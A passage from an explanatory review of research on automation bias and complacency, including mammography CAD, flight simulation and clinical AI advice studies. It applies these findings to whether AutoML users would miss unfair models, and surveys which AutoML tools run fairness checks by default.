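| Type of case | Correct decisions without CAD | Correct decisions with CAD |
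|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 90% | 81% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong places | 66% | 53% |
| Cancer, no marks | 46% | 21% |
| Healthy, no marks | 88% | 94% |

For unmarked cancers, the detection rate with CAD was less than half the rate without it. Alberdi and colleagues asked six experienced readers to look again, this time knowing the answers, and concluded that six of the 30 cancers were probably undetectable on film. Excluding those six, the detection rate for unmarked cancers was still much lower with CAD (33%) than without it (54%).

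The researchers did not assign readers to the two conditions at random, because they only thought of the second study after seeing the results of the first. Judging by qualifications, this shouldn't have hurt the CAD group, which had 12 radiologists compared with six in the other. But the CAD group also did somewhat worse on correctly marked cancers, where the software should have helped. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but it may mean that these readers were generally more reluctant to send women for further tests. If so, about nine of the 25 percentage points lost on unmarked cancers could be due to the readers, leaving about 16 due to the missing marks.

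Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations for the errors readers made when marks were missing. Readers may have searched a film less thoroughly when it had no marks, which is complacency in the usual sense. Or they may have found something ambiguous and decided it was probably nothing because the software hadn't marked it. In that case they had looked, but the missing mark changed how they judged what they saw.

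This is the closest match among the experiments to an AutoML tool that shows no fairness warning. A loan officer might wonder about the postcode column, see no warning from the software, and move on. Like the readers, she has time to look further, but a mistake would harm someone else and she is unlikely to find out about it. Only ten of the 20 readers who used CAD returned a questionnaire afterwards, but four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, although it had missed about twice that proportion. Five found its marks more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones.

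The readers had some reason to find the absence of marks reassuring. About a third of the cases in the earlier trial were cancers, but each set of 60 contained only one or two unmarked cancers, alongside six to 11 unmarked healthy cases. A reader who saw an unmarked case could therefore put the chance of cancer at between 8% and 25%.

With AutoML, what the absence of a warning is worth depends on whether the tool ran a check. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence,

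P(gap | no warning) = P(no warning | gap) × P(gap) / P(no warning).

The invented alarm from earlier catches 90% of serious gaps and wrongly flags 20% of the other models. If one model in 20 again has a serious gap, and the alarm runs and gives no warning, the chance of a gap falls from 5% to 0.10 × 0.05 / 0.765, or about 0.7%. If the tool runs no check, it gives no warning whether or not there is a gap, and the chance stays at 5%. The screen looks the same in both cases, so when no check has run, a user who assumes the software would have flagged a problem underestimates the risk by a factor of nearly eight.

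The mammography readers knew that CAD checks films for cancer, so a film without marks could reassure them. A missing warning can reassure AutoML users only if they believe that the tool checks for unfairness, or at least that it would flag anything seriously wrong. Some users may believe this, especially if the tool warns them about other problems, such as missing values. If users accept the defaults because they have never thought about fairness, that is a recognition error rather than complacency, and the mammography results don't help to explain it.

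### When looking rarely makes sense

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki (2000) objected that missed failures don't prove complacency. An operator can't watch several instruments at once, and even a sensible operator, who looks least often at the instruments that rarely fail, will sometimes miss a failure. To prove complacency, they argued, a researcher must work out how often an ideal operator would look and then show that the real one looked less often.

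If a fault lasts *d* seconds and an operator looks at the gauge every *T* seconds, where *T* is longer than *d*, the chance of catching the fault is *d*/*T*. In Skitka's experiment, a gauge stayed in its red zone for ten seconds unless the student responded. Someone who looked every 10.3 seconds would catch 97% of such faults, and someone who looked every 17 seconds would catch 59%. Those are roughly the success rates of the students without and with the aid, though two of the six events involved the map, so this is only an illustration. The gap between the groups could therefore come from looking every 17 seconds instead of about every ten, which is not reckless when an aid announces 94% of events.

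The aided students' better overall score supports Moray and Inagaki, but their joystick tracking fits less well. If the students had saved attention on the gauges and put it to good use, their tracking might have improved, but it didn't improve significantly. Following the wrong instructions is also harder to excuse, because the student only had to glance at one known place before pressing the button.

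In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) take the objection further by arguing that a reader can do worse with CAD without trusting it or being careless. A screening clinic can handle only so many follow-up tests. If the software leads readers to send more women for them, readers may have to demand stronger evidence in the cases where it found nothing. They will then miss some cancers that they would have caught alone, even if they catch more in total. Checking false marks also takes time and concentration, which leaves less of both for the rest of the film. The paper's diagram of these routes includes "complacency" as only one of several.

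Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) came closest to meeting Moray and Inagaki's demand. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The researchers knew which readings participants had to open to verify each diagnosis, and the computer recorded which ones they opened. The researchers could therefore compare the two instead of inferring carelessness from a mistake. Participants verified too little, and when the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least.

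This addresses the criticism that complacency is only a label applied after an error, because the measurement comes before the error. It doesn't fully address Moray and Inagaki's objection, though. If opening readings takes time and the aid is nearly always right, it may not be worth opening every reading needed to verify a diagnosis completely. A person who sensibly stopped halfway for that reason would still have counted as complacent.

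A researcher could adapt the method to AutoML fairly easily. To verify the loan model, a user would need at least two figures that the default screen doesn't show: the share of creditworthy applicants approved in group A and the share in group B. With a preset check, the user would also need to open the settings for the metric, the threshold and the list of groups. A log could record how many of these each user opened. The objection that checking takes too much effort is also weaker here, because a pilot has to decide many times an hour where to look, whereas a loan officer could look once before deployment, and the model might then decide thousands of applications.

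### Warnings that people learn to ignore

A vendor might respond by adding more warnings, but that can cause the opposite problem, where users ignore correct warnings. Early tests of the CAD software found that it detected around 90% of cancers but made an average of 2.06 marks per case. Nearly all of those marks must have been false, since most women in a screening programme don't have cancer. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues describe a "cry wolf" situation, in which a reader sees a correct mark among a cluster of obviously false ones, dismisses them all, and misses a cancer that the software had found.

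The false marks also made unmarked films more reassuring, because a film without marks stands out when the software marks almost everything. People can therefore learn to ignore the software's marks while still relying on it when it marks nothing, so their trust in it doesn't simply rise or fall.

A fairness panel could easily raise too many false alarms. Suppose it makes 20 comparisons between groups defined by sex, age band, region and so on, and each comparison has a 5% chance of raising a false flag in a model with no real problem. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so most acceptable models would come with a warning.

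People may also give up on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people make forecasts and then choose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform them. Similarly, in the coupon experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, most students chose their own answers over those of a more accurate aid.

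These results are consistent with the experiments in which people over-relied on automation. In both studies of avoidance, people had their own answer to use instead, and those who abandoned the algorithm had seen where it went wrong. An AutoML user generally has no such answer and doesn't see where the model went wrong. A creditworthy applicant whom the model rejects never gets the chance to repay a loan, so the bank's records don't show that the rejection was a mistake. The bank sees only the errors that led to bad loans. A run of those might well lead a loan officer to stop using the model, but it would give her no particular reason to look at how it treats group B.

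### Do the effects hold with newer AI?

Much of this work is decades old, and software has improved considerably since. Users might need to check modern AI less, or they might watch it more warily after years of news about its mistakes. But recent experiments in medical imaging suggest that people still follow wrong advice.

The largest drop in accuracy comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes it as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Even very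 experienced readers' accuracy fell to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

That large fall combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice, because both figures come from readers who saw a suggestion. Skitka and Alberdi could separate the two effects because they also had people work without the aid. After the opening run, the suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. It isn't clear which way this biases the result. Frequent errors give readers more chances to become suspicious, so rarer errors might mislead even more of them.

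In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI program's findings and once without. Some of the findings wrongly marked harmless features of the blood vessels as possible aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with these false findings as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when working alone, but in only seven when they could see the findings. The most experienced readers' ratings didn't change. The nine readers covered three levels of experience, so each of these figures probably comes from about three people, and one suggestible reader could have changed it a lot.

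Telling people that the AI makes mistakes may not stop them from following its wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, describes work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. Skitka's students had a similar warning and still followed most of the wrong instructions.

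The older effect therefore holds fairly well for wrong advice, which corresponds to a preset fairness check that reports a misleading pass. These newer experiments on wrong suggestions provide less evidence about AI that gives no advice on the relevant point, as when an AutoML tool has no fairness check switched on. However, Patterson and Kunar (2024) write in *The message matters* that earlier research on CAD found more misses as well as more false alarms when the software failed, which agrees with Alberdi and colleagues' results from 20 years before.

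Patterson and Kunar also tested an aid that looks more like an AutoML screen. Most CAD software puts eye-catching marks on the image itself, but theirs displayed a message beside the mammogram saying that a cancer might be present. They varied how certain the message sounded, and this affected how well people detected cancer. A fairness check also reports its result in words, and "passed" may discourage a second look more than "ratio 0.85, threshold 0.80, two groups compared" would. Conversational tools could make the problem worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than an AI system's output deserves, but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

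## Whether expertise, training or accountability protects people

Many of the founding experiments on automation complacency used beginners, so the finding isn't limited to professionals. The people who missed failures in the 1993 flight simulation weren't pilots, and the participants in Thackray and Touchstone's radar study and Skitka's experiments were students. Researchers then had to find out whether professionals behave any differently.

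Experts are somewhat less prone to automation complacency, but they aren't immune. Singh, Molloy and colleagues (1998) gave pilots and non-pilots the same simulated flight tasks. Both groups showed complacency, though the pilots caught more of the automation's failures. Galster and Parasuraman (2001) tested private pilots with instrument ratings, who missed more engine malfunctions when an automated system monitored the engines than when they did it themselves.

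Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that warned of aircraft on conflicting paths. When the aid worked, the controllers performed better and found the job less demanding. When it failed, they were less likely to notice a particular conflict than when they had no aid. Eye-tracking showed that the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often with the aid than without it, as the attention model predicts. Because eye-tracking recorded where the controllers looked, the researchers did not have to infer inattention from the miss.

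This research can therefore apply to AutoML users who are novices. But "novice" can mean several things, and the novices in the laboratory had some knowledge that an AutoML user may lack.

### What the laboratory novices had been taught

Someone who supervises automation can have three kinds of knowledge, and can have any one without the others. They can know the task, as a loan officer knows lending. They can know the automation, as a data scientist knows how AutoML software chooses a model. Or they can know what kind of failure to look for and where it would show up.

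Skitka's students had no expertise in flying or in the automated aid, but before they began, she warned them about its mistakes and showed them what to check instead. They also had two five-minute practice trials with feedback. When she asked the aided students afterwards, every one remembered that the gauges were accurate, so not knowing where to look doesn't explain the events they missed.

A loan officer using AutoML may never have had a comparable briefing. She may know a lot about credit risk but not that a model can reject creditworthy people in one group more often than in another, or that comparing the groups would reveal this. A hired data scientist may not know this either. No one can promise the loan officer that her "gauges" are accurate, because the records of who is creditworthy may be skewed.

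The laboratory results are limited in what they can predict about AutoML users because they concern people who knew what to check and didn't check it. An AutoML user who doesn't know what to check is making a recognition error instead.

### Experience in the task

Recent experiments with AI advice mostly compare people with more and less experience in the task. One, reported in *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), makes it possible to separate the effect of wrong advice from the difficulty of the questions. After a short course on effective praise, 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. In four of the five rounds, they also saw a language model's verdict, which the researchers had arranged to be wrong in four of every 20 cases.

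In the paper's overall averages, tutors went along with the model's errors 66.0% of the time and the others 74.4%. These averages understate how often people went along with errors after seeing the model's verdicts, because they include the round in which nobody saw them. The table shows that round separately from the average of the other four.

| Share of cases judged wrongly | Tutors | Non-tutors |
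|---|---|---|
| Cases the AI got wrong, no advice shown | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Cases the AI got wrong, advice shown | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Cases the AI got right, no advice shown | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Cases the AI got right, advice shown | 18.1% | 10.8% |

Wrong advice raised the tutors' error rate by 18 percentage points and the non-tutors' by 26. Without advice, the tutors were right no more often than the non-tutors (69.6% and 71.4%), so better judgement doesn't seem to explain the difference. Perhaps the tutors were more confident in themselves. They also rejected more of the good advice, and since most of the advice was good, the non-tutors were more accurate overall. The groups differed in other ways, including age (the tutors averaged 22 and the non-tutors 39), so tutoring experience may not be what made the tutors more resistant.

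The tutors' advantage also shrank when the model gave written reasons. With those reasons and no other aid, tutors accepted 75.0% of the model's errors and non-tutors accepted 79.7%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. An AutoML tool that explains its model recommendations in fluent prose might have a similar effect on an experienced loan officer.

In medicine, experience often helps, but how much it helps varies widely. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, had 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers look for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. The AI was right on 12 of the 21 examinations. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6% among the students and 4.3% among the qualified radiographers. All of them had recorded their own opinion before seeing the AI's, which may have limited both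 drops.

The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues produced much larger drops, and moderate experience hardly helped. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, moderately experienced readers rated only 24.8% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, about five percentage points more than inexperienced readers and far less than very experienced ones.

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), a study of ear infections, found a steadier improvement with experience. It uses an index of automation bias on which a value above 1 means the AI is misleading clinicians towards the wrong diagnosis. The index was 1.4 for medical students and fell with each step in experience, to 0.9 for doctors with 11 years or more. The experienced doctors were also less inclined than the students to keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right, so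 their lower index wasn't just a result of being more reluctant to change their minds.

Experts don't always show such good judgement. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), a study of doctors assessing Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet, experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI's suggestion was also correct. In a general-knowledge competition, by contrast, stronger players matched their trust to the AI's performance better. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a mismatch of 8% for high-skill players and 22% for low-skill ones.

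Comparisons across tasks are harder to interpret. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading advice cut non-experts' accuracy on the affected cases from 51.2% to 34.0% in a task about art, and professionals' accuracy from 51.0% to 43.9% in a task about skin conditions. The professionals' accuracy fell less than half as much, but expertise may not be the reason, because the two groups did different tasks.

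The wider medical literature is just as mixed. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, found 11 studies of whether expertise changes what clinicians do with AI advice. In four, experts followed the advice less often than novices. The other seven found no clear relationship, though some may have been too small to detect one. The tutors' results show that following advice less often isn't necessarily an improvement.

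People with little experience of a task are probably more easily misled by wrong advice about it, which makes over-reliance by non-expert AutoML users more plausible. An experienced loan officer may still be misled, because her experience is with individual applications. A radiologist can compare a suggestion with the film in front of her. But the invented loan model wrongly rejects 30 more creditworthy people than it would at group A's rate, and these extra rejections are scattered among 400 applicants, where each may look reasonable by itself.

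Professional training may help little when people can't apply what they know. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, and analysed the choices of 105 physicians. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw the outcome after each decision.

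The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50. Members of the public had made the same mistake in an earlier experiment by the same researchers. The physicians' choices probably made it harder for them to learn how effective the drug was. On average they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had little to compare the recoveries with.

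### Expertise in the automation

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a trial that offers the most direct recent evidence on whether teaching people about AI protects them against automation bias. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted it.

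Those who received flawed advice did significantly worse. Patel, in a newsletter on AI in healthcare, reports that the comparison group had an average diagnostic score of 84.9% and the group with flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower. He concludes that the problem isn't one of education.

The trial can't show whether training protected physicians, because all 44 had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have done much worse. The comparison group also had ChatGPT, with correct suggestions, so the 14-point difference combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. The trial supports only the conclusion that 20 hours of training and the freedom to ignore the tool didn't fully protect physicians from bad advice.

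Knowing how machine learning works may not make people more sceptical of its output either. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (2026) asked 57 master's students in computer science to assess security recommendations attributed to either a person or an AI. Expertise in machine learning made no detectable difference to whether students agreed with the recommendations. Those with more expertise in security agreed more often, which was probably sensible, since the recommendations came from reports by the Dutch national cyber security centre.

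Neither study tested whether people knew about the specific failure they had to find. Someone can understand how a neural network learns and not know that a model with 87% overall accuracy can have an equal opportunity gap of 0.15. An hour of training on that point might help AutoML users more than a general course, though neither study tried this.

### Practice, briefings and meeting a failure

Practice with a system may not make novices better at supervising it. Singh, Sharma and Parasuraman (2001) found that an hour of practice didn't prevent complacency in a flight simulation. This may be because complacency comes partly from learned carelessness. People who spend an hour with a tool that seems to work learn how to operate it, but they may also come to think that checking is a waste of time. A vendor's tutorial that takes users smoothly from upload to deployment could have the same effect.

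Telling people to check an aid protects them no better by itself. In the experiment with one- and two-person crews, Skitka gave participants one of three kinds of training. She told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions and a second group that they must. She told the third group that they must verify them too, but also explained that people tend to over-rely on such aids, described omission and commission errors, and told them how to avoid both.

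Out of six wrong instructions, participants followed an average of 3.84 when told that they could verify and 3.31 when told that they must. Those told about the typical errors followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other groups. Explaining how people go wrong therefore helped, although simply ordering them to verify did not. Even with the explanation, participants still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions, and it made no detectable difference to omission errors.

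That last result is discouraging for tools that run no fairness check, because their users may do nothing when nothing prompts them. But a briefing on fairness might help more than Skitka's did. Her students already knew which gauges to watch, so her briefing could only warn them about their own habits. An AutoML user who has never heard of a fairness check would also learn that it exists and what it measures.

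Having a second crew member in that experiment didn't help either, even though both members were responsible for monitoring. Skitka cites earlier research in which people working in threes on a vigilance task made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

A companion study at NASA's Ames Research Center, which Mosier and colleagues published in 2001, found automation bias in professional two-pilot crews too. But according to Skitka, that simulation had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it can't show how much the second pilot helped. The evidence that a second person makes no difference comes mainly from students. A bank shouldn't count on a compliance officer's sign-off on each model to catch unfairness, especially if the officer sees the same leaderboard as the model's builder and assumes the builder has looked further.

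Experiencing an aid's failures during training has worked better than being warned about them. In the process-control experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), some participants encountered wrong diagnoses from the aid during training, while others were only told that it could be wrong. Those who had encountered wrong diagnoses later checked more of the readings needed to verify the aid's diagnoses. They still didn't check all of them, so the training reduced complacency but didn't eliminate it.

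This fits the idea of learned carelessness, and in later experiments with similar aids, a failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice did. AutoML users rarely notice such a failure in ordinary work, because an unfair model trains, ranks and deploys like any other. An instructor would have to stage one, for instance by having users pick the top model from a leaderboard and then showing them its results by group. This exercise is a promising remedy, but it would both teach users what the failure looks like and reduce their trust in the tool, so it would be a poor test of whether they had lacked knowledge or been too trusting.

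### Having to justify the result

People who expect to explain their decisions may take more care over them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this with 181 non-pilots who performed simulated flight tasks with an imperfect aid. The researchers made some participants accountable for their overall performance and others for particular aspects of it, such as accuracy or speed. Those accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors, but those accountable for speed did not.

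Accountability is one of the few measures that reduced omission errors; a briefing and a second crew member did not. A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. People with the less reliable aid made more errors, except when the researchers had made them accountable.

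In *Automation Bias*, by contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect on their performance. Professionals may already feel so responsible for their work that an experimenter's demand adds little. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever condition they were in, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, and it is only a correlation. Conscientious pilots might both feel accountable and check more.

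AutoML users could resemble either the students or the pilots. A personnel manager who builds a hiring model as a side project may feel no more responsible for its errors than a student does for a simulated gauge. If so, being held accountable could make the manager check much more. A credit analyst who already has to defend lending decisions to auditors may behave more like the pilots. If accountability did increase checking, it would be hard to tell whether users had been inattentive or had lacked an incentive to check, because both kinds of users would respond to it.

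What the user is accountable for matters more. In the flight experiment, students accountable for accuracy had to answer for responding correctly to every event, including those the aid missed. They could improve their accuracy only by looking at the gauges. In AutoML, "accuracy" usually means a single figure at the top of the leaderboard, which the software has already maximised. A manager who tells a loan officer to get the most accurate model she can has given her no reason to open the fairness panel, whatever the law may require of the bank.

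Such an instruction could even have the same effect as accountability for speed, by directing the loan officer's effort away from the check. The two invented loan models are equally accurate, so to make her look for the difference between them, her manager would have to ask her to account for each group's results. She would also have to know how to get those results.

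## Audits of AutoML tools and interviews with their users

How the loan officer would get results for each group depends on her software. The case for expecting complacency assumes that AutoML tools skip fairness checks unless someone asks for one. One researcher has tested that assumption twice by inspecting the tools, and readers can partly check his findings against the vendors' manuals.

### Four tools in 2023

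Narayanan started from a list of 16 AutoML tools and chose four with point-and-click interfaces: RapidMiner Studio, H2O Studio, DataRobot and Dataiku. He excluded the cloud services of Google, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft because using them requires some understanding of the wider platform. He then trained models on the same bank data in each tool and examined the tools under ten headings, from how they handle missing values to their documentation. Under each heading he looked for features that promote fairness, features that help users find problems, and options that let users make changes.

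None of the four tools had features for fairness-aware training, in which the software takes differences between groups into account while it builds the model. Only Dataiku could evaluate a finished model with group metrics, and it offered four, including demographic parity and equality of opportunity. RapidMiner could flag sensitive columns. No tool prompted users to state what the model was for, and none displayed the limits of the model it had built. All four showed which columns were most relevant to the predictions, so a user could have learned that postcode mattered a lot, but in three of the tools the user could not have learned whether it led to fewer loans for group B.

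The auditor worked alone, so nobody knows whether a second assessor would have found the same features. He also describes the task as predicting credit default, although the data come from a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing campaign. The file records whether each customer had credit in default, but people normally use it to predict whether a customer will take out a fixed-term deposit, as Microsoft does in an AutoML tutorial. The confusion matters less than it would if he had measured gaps between groups, because a tool's menus are the same whatever data the user loads.

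His finding about DataRobot is harder to accept. DataRobot's page advertising its bias tests includes a screenshot from May 2021, more than two years before the audit. He may have used a version without the tests, or he may have overlooked them, since they are behind a link to advanced options. If he overlooked them, he did so while looking for fairness features, so complacency would not explain the oversight. A loan officer who isn't looking for such features would presumably do no better.

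### Eight tools and six sets of personnel records

The same researcher's doctoral thesis, *Designing for Ethical AI*, dated October 2025, covers those four products and four code libraries for programmers: AutoGluon, FLAML, PyCaret and H2O's Python library. He rated about 80 features in each tool as present, partial or missing. DataRobot had 85% of them in full, Dataiku 70%, RapidMiner 23% and H2O Studio 19%, while the code libraries averaged 5%. Across all eight tools, 173 of the 640 ratings were "present", which is 27%, though the thesis gives 29%. The list also includes features such as navigation menus, user training and incident reporting, so a tool can score 85% and still run no fairness checks by default.

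He also ran seven of the tools on six sets of personnel records (H2O Studio had too many bugs to build a model) and measured the gaps between groups with a separate code library. By his ratings for each dataset, 20 of the 41 usable models were fair, 10 were partially biased and 11 were highly biased, and no tool produced a fair model every time.

The table shows each tool's feature score alongside its equal opportunity gap between genders on two of the larger datasets. One has promotion data on over 54,000 employees, and the other has recruitment data on 4,000 applicants.

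| Tool | Features present | Gap, promotions | Gap, recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataRobot | 85% | 0.027 | 0.823 |
| Dataiku | 70% | 0.073 | 0.082 |
| RapidMiner | 23% | 0.157 | 0.071 |
| H2O library | about 5% | 0.012 | 0.331 |
| PyCaret | about 5% | 0.009 | 0.226 |
| AutoGluon | about 5% | 0.007 | 0.120 |
| FLAML | about 5% | 0.004 | 0.096 |

On the promotion data, RapidMiner's model recommended about 13% of the deserving men and 29% of the deserving women. The four code libraries, which have almost no fairness features, had gaps of about one percentage point or less on the same data. DataRobot, which has the most fairness features, had the largest gap on the recruitment data. Its model selected none of the qualified applicants whose gender was recorded as "Other". This could be partly chance if the test data included only a few such applicants, but the software gave no warning about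 it.

A fairness feature therefore protects people only if someone uses it. DataRobot has a safeguard that might have caught the problem. According to DataRobot, the software warns the user when a group is too rare to support firm conclusions, for example when only seven of 10,000 rows have a particular value for race. But it runs that test only on a column the user has already chosen for bias mitigation.

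The differences between tools are less certain than they appear in the table. The thesis gives only one set of results for each tool on each dataset. AutoML algorithms involve some randomness, as Microsoft notes of its own product, so repeating a job can change the scores. The write-up is also inconsistent in places. It describes Dataiku's model for one hiring dataset as making perfect predictions in one passage and as rejecting every applicant in another.

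Even the best result is doubtful. Every tool got a "fair" rating on only one dataset, which had just 215 rows, and several models made perfect or nearly perfect predictions on it. The thesis suggests that the models overfitted, or memorised the data. Leakage is a likelier explanation. About 31% of the people in the file have no salary recorded, and someone who wasn't hired has no salary to record, so the blanks may have revealed who was hired. Filling them with the column's average, as many default pipelines do, wouldn't hide this, because the filled rows would all share one value that a model could detect. A model that gets every answer right this way has no equal opportunity gap, but it would be useless for judging applicants whose outcomes aren't yet known.

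The thesis concludes that many interfaces encourage users to trust a model too much. No users took part in the study; the researcher worked through the screens as he thought a non-expert would. The conclusion may be true, but this method can only show what a non-expert would encounter, not how they would respond.

### What the vendors' manuals say about defaults

Most large vendors now offer some kind of fairness check, including the four cloud providers that the first audit left out. The vendors differ in how much the user has to do to get one.

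Azure Machine Learning's Responsible AI dashboard includes an assessment of group fairness. To get the dashboard, the user has to select "Explain best model" and choose serverless computing, and generating it can take up to 40 minutes. Some users will get the fairness assessment without looking for it, because Microsoft's *Train a classification model with no-code AutoML* instructs beginners to enable the option, which it describes as a way to explain the best model.

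Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has separate bias checks for data and for trained models. *Generate Reports for Bias in Pre-training Data in SageMaker Studio* explains how the user adds a bias report to the data by hand, choosing the column to predict, the column to examine for bias and the metrics. For a trained model, *Fairness, model explainability and bias detection with SageMaker Clarify* instructs the user to set up a separate processing job. *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics* describes eleven metrics the user can choose from for trained models.

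In Google's version, part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), the user adds the bias metrics to a pipeline as extra components. Google Cloud's *Introduction to model evaluation for fairness* uses a fictional college to show what else the user must decide. The model accepts 50 of 60 deserving applicants from California and all 20 from Florida, a gap of 0.17 in acceptance rates. To calculate this gap, the user must first choose the two states as the groups and count admission with or without a scholarship as the same good outcome. If the model gave most of its scholarships to Floridians, the gap would not reveal this.

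DataRobot requires the most decisions but gives more help with them. The user names up to ten protected columns, the favourable outcome, a metric and a threshold. A "Help me choose" button opens a questionnaire that recommends a metric, though the manual cautions that the recommendation isn't necessarily the right one. A non-expert may well accept it anyway, which would in effect make it another default. The check covers only yes-or-no predictions, and protected columns must contain categories, so users must first group ages in years into bands. DataRobot explains that users can set up the check after training, unlike in Azure, so a user who learns about fairness late can still test the models already on the leaderboard.

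The AutoML tool from Esri, a mapping software company, has settings for a sensitive attribute and a fairness metric that affect how it builds the model. None of the four products in the 2023 audit appeared to offer such settings.

In the table below, the Dataiku and H2O Studio entries rely on the thesis and the earlier audit, and the other entries rely on the vendors' documentation.

| Tool | Fairness check | On by default? | What the user must supply |
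|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Machine Learning | Group fairness assessment in a dashboard, still in preview | Only with "Explain best model" selected before training | The option and serverless computing |
| AWS SageMaker | Bias report on the data; eleven metrics for trained models | No, the user adds a report or sets up a separate job | The outcome, the column to examine and the metrics |
| Google Cloud | Metrics for bias in data and in models | No, the user adds components to a pipeline | The groups and the positive outcome |
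| DataRobot | Choice of five types of metric, with optional mitigation | No, but available before or after training | Protected columns, favourable outcome, metric and threshold |
| IBM AutoAI | Ratio of approval rates, usually with a threshold of 0.8 | No, the user enables it in a Fairness tab | The favourable outcome, and any groups the software doesn't detect |
| Esri ArcGIS Pro | Fairness metric used during training | No, the user fills in the fairness settings | The sensitive attribute and the metric |
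| Dataiku | Report with four group metrics | No, it is a plugin | The groups to compare |
| H2O Studio | Basic bias detection; no group metrics in the 2023 audit | No, it needs manual set-up | The sensitive columns |

Some AutoML tools can now check for unfairness, and some may always have been able to, but a user who changes no settings will rarely get a check. Azure comes closest to being an exception.

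Vendors have a reason for this beyond neglect. Software can calculate accuracy from the target column alone, but comparing groups also requires identifying the column that defines them and the outcome people want. IBM's automatic detection can help, but it relies on recognisable column names and would presumably miss a column called "seg_2". Some files have no column that identifies groups.

A vendor could add a set-up page asking which columns describe groups of people, which would at least alert users to the issue of fairness. Weerts and colleagues suggest that future systems flag very small groups, and groups with very different rates of the outcome, and then prompt the user to respond. The groups would still have to be specified in the software, but users would no longer have to think of checking for these problems themselves.

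### Building fairness into the search

A fairness check after training can only show that the selected model has a problem. Fairness-aware AutoML instead includes the gap between groups in the search, and Weerts and colleagues describe two ways to do this.

One is to make fairness a constraint. The tool still minimises the loss *L*, but considers only models whose gap *G* is within a limit *ε* set in advance:

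minimise *L*(*A*, *λ*) subject to *G*(*A*, *λ*) ≤ *ε*.

The other approach is to make fairness a second objective. The tool then looks for the Pareto set, the models that no other model beats on one measure without doing worse on the other.

Suppose a search finds four loan models. The first has an accuracy of 88% and a gap of 0.16, the second 87% and 0.09, the third 85% and 0.03, and the fourth 84% and 0.10. An ordinary leaderboard puts the 88% model on top. The constrained search returns the 87% model if the gap is limited to 0.10, and the 85% model if it is limited to 0.05. A search with two objectives drops only the 84% model, which is worse than the 87% model on both measures, and leaves the user to choose among the other three.

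The difference matters considerably for a user inclined to accept defaults. The constrained search returns one model that already meets a fairness requirement, and whoever set *ε* made the difficult decision. If the vendor set it, the user may never learn that there was a decision. With two objectives, the user has to choose a model and can see the trade-offs of each, unless the tool marks one as recommended.

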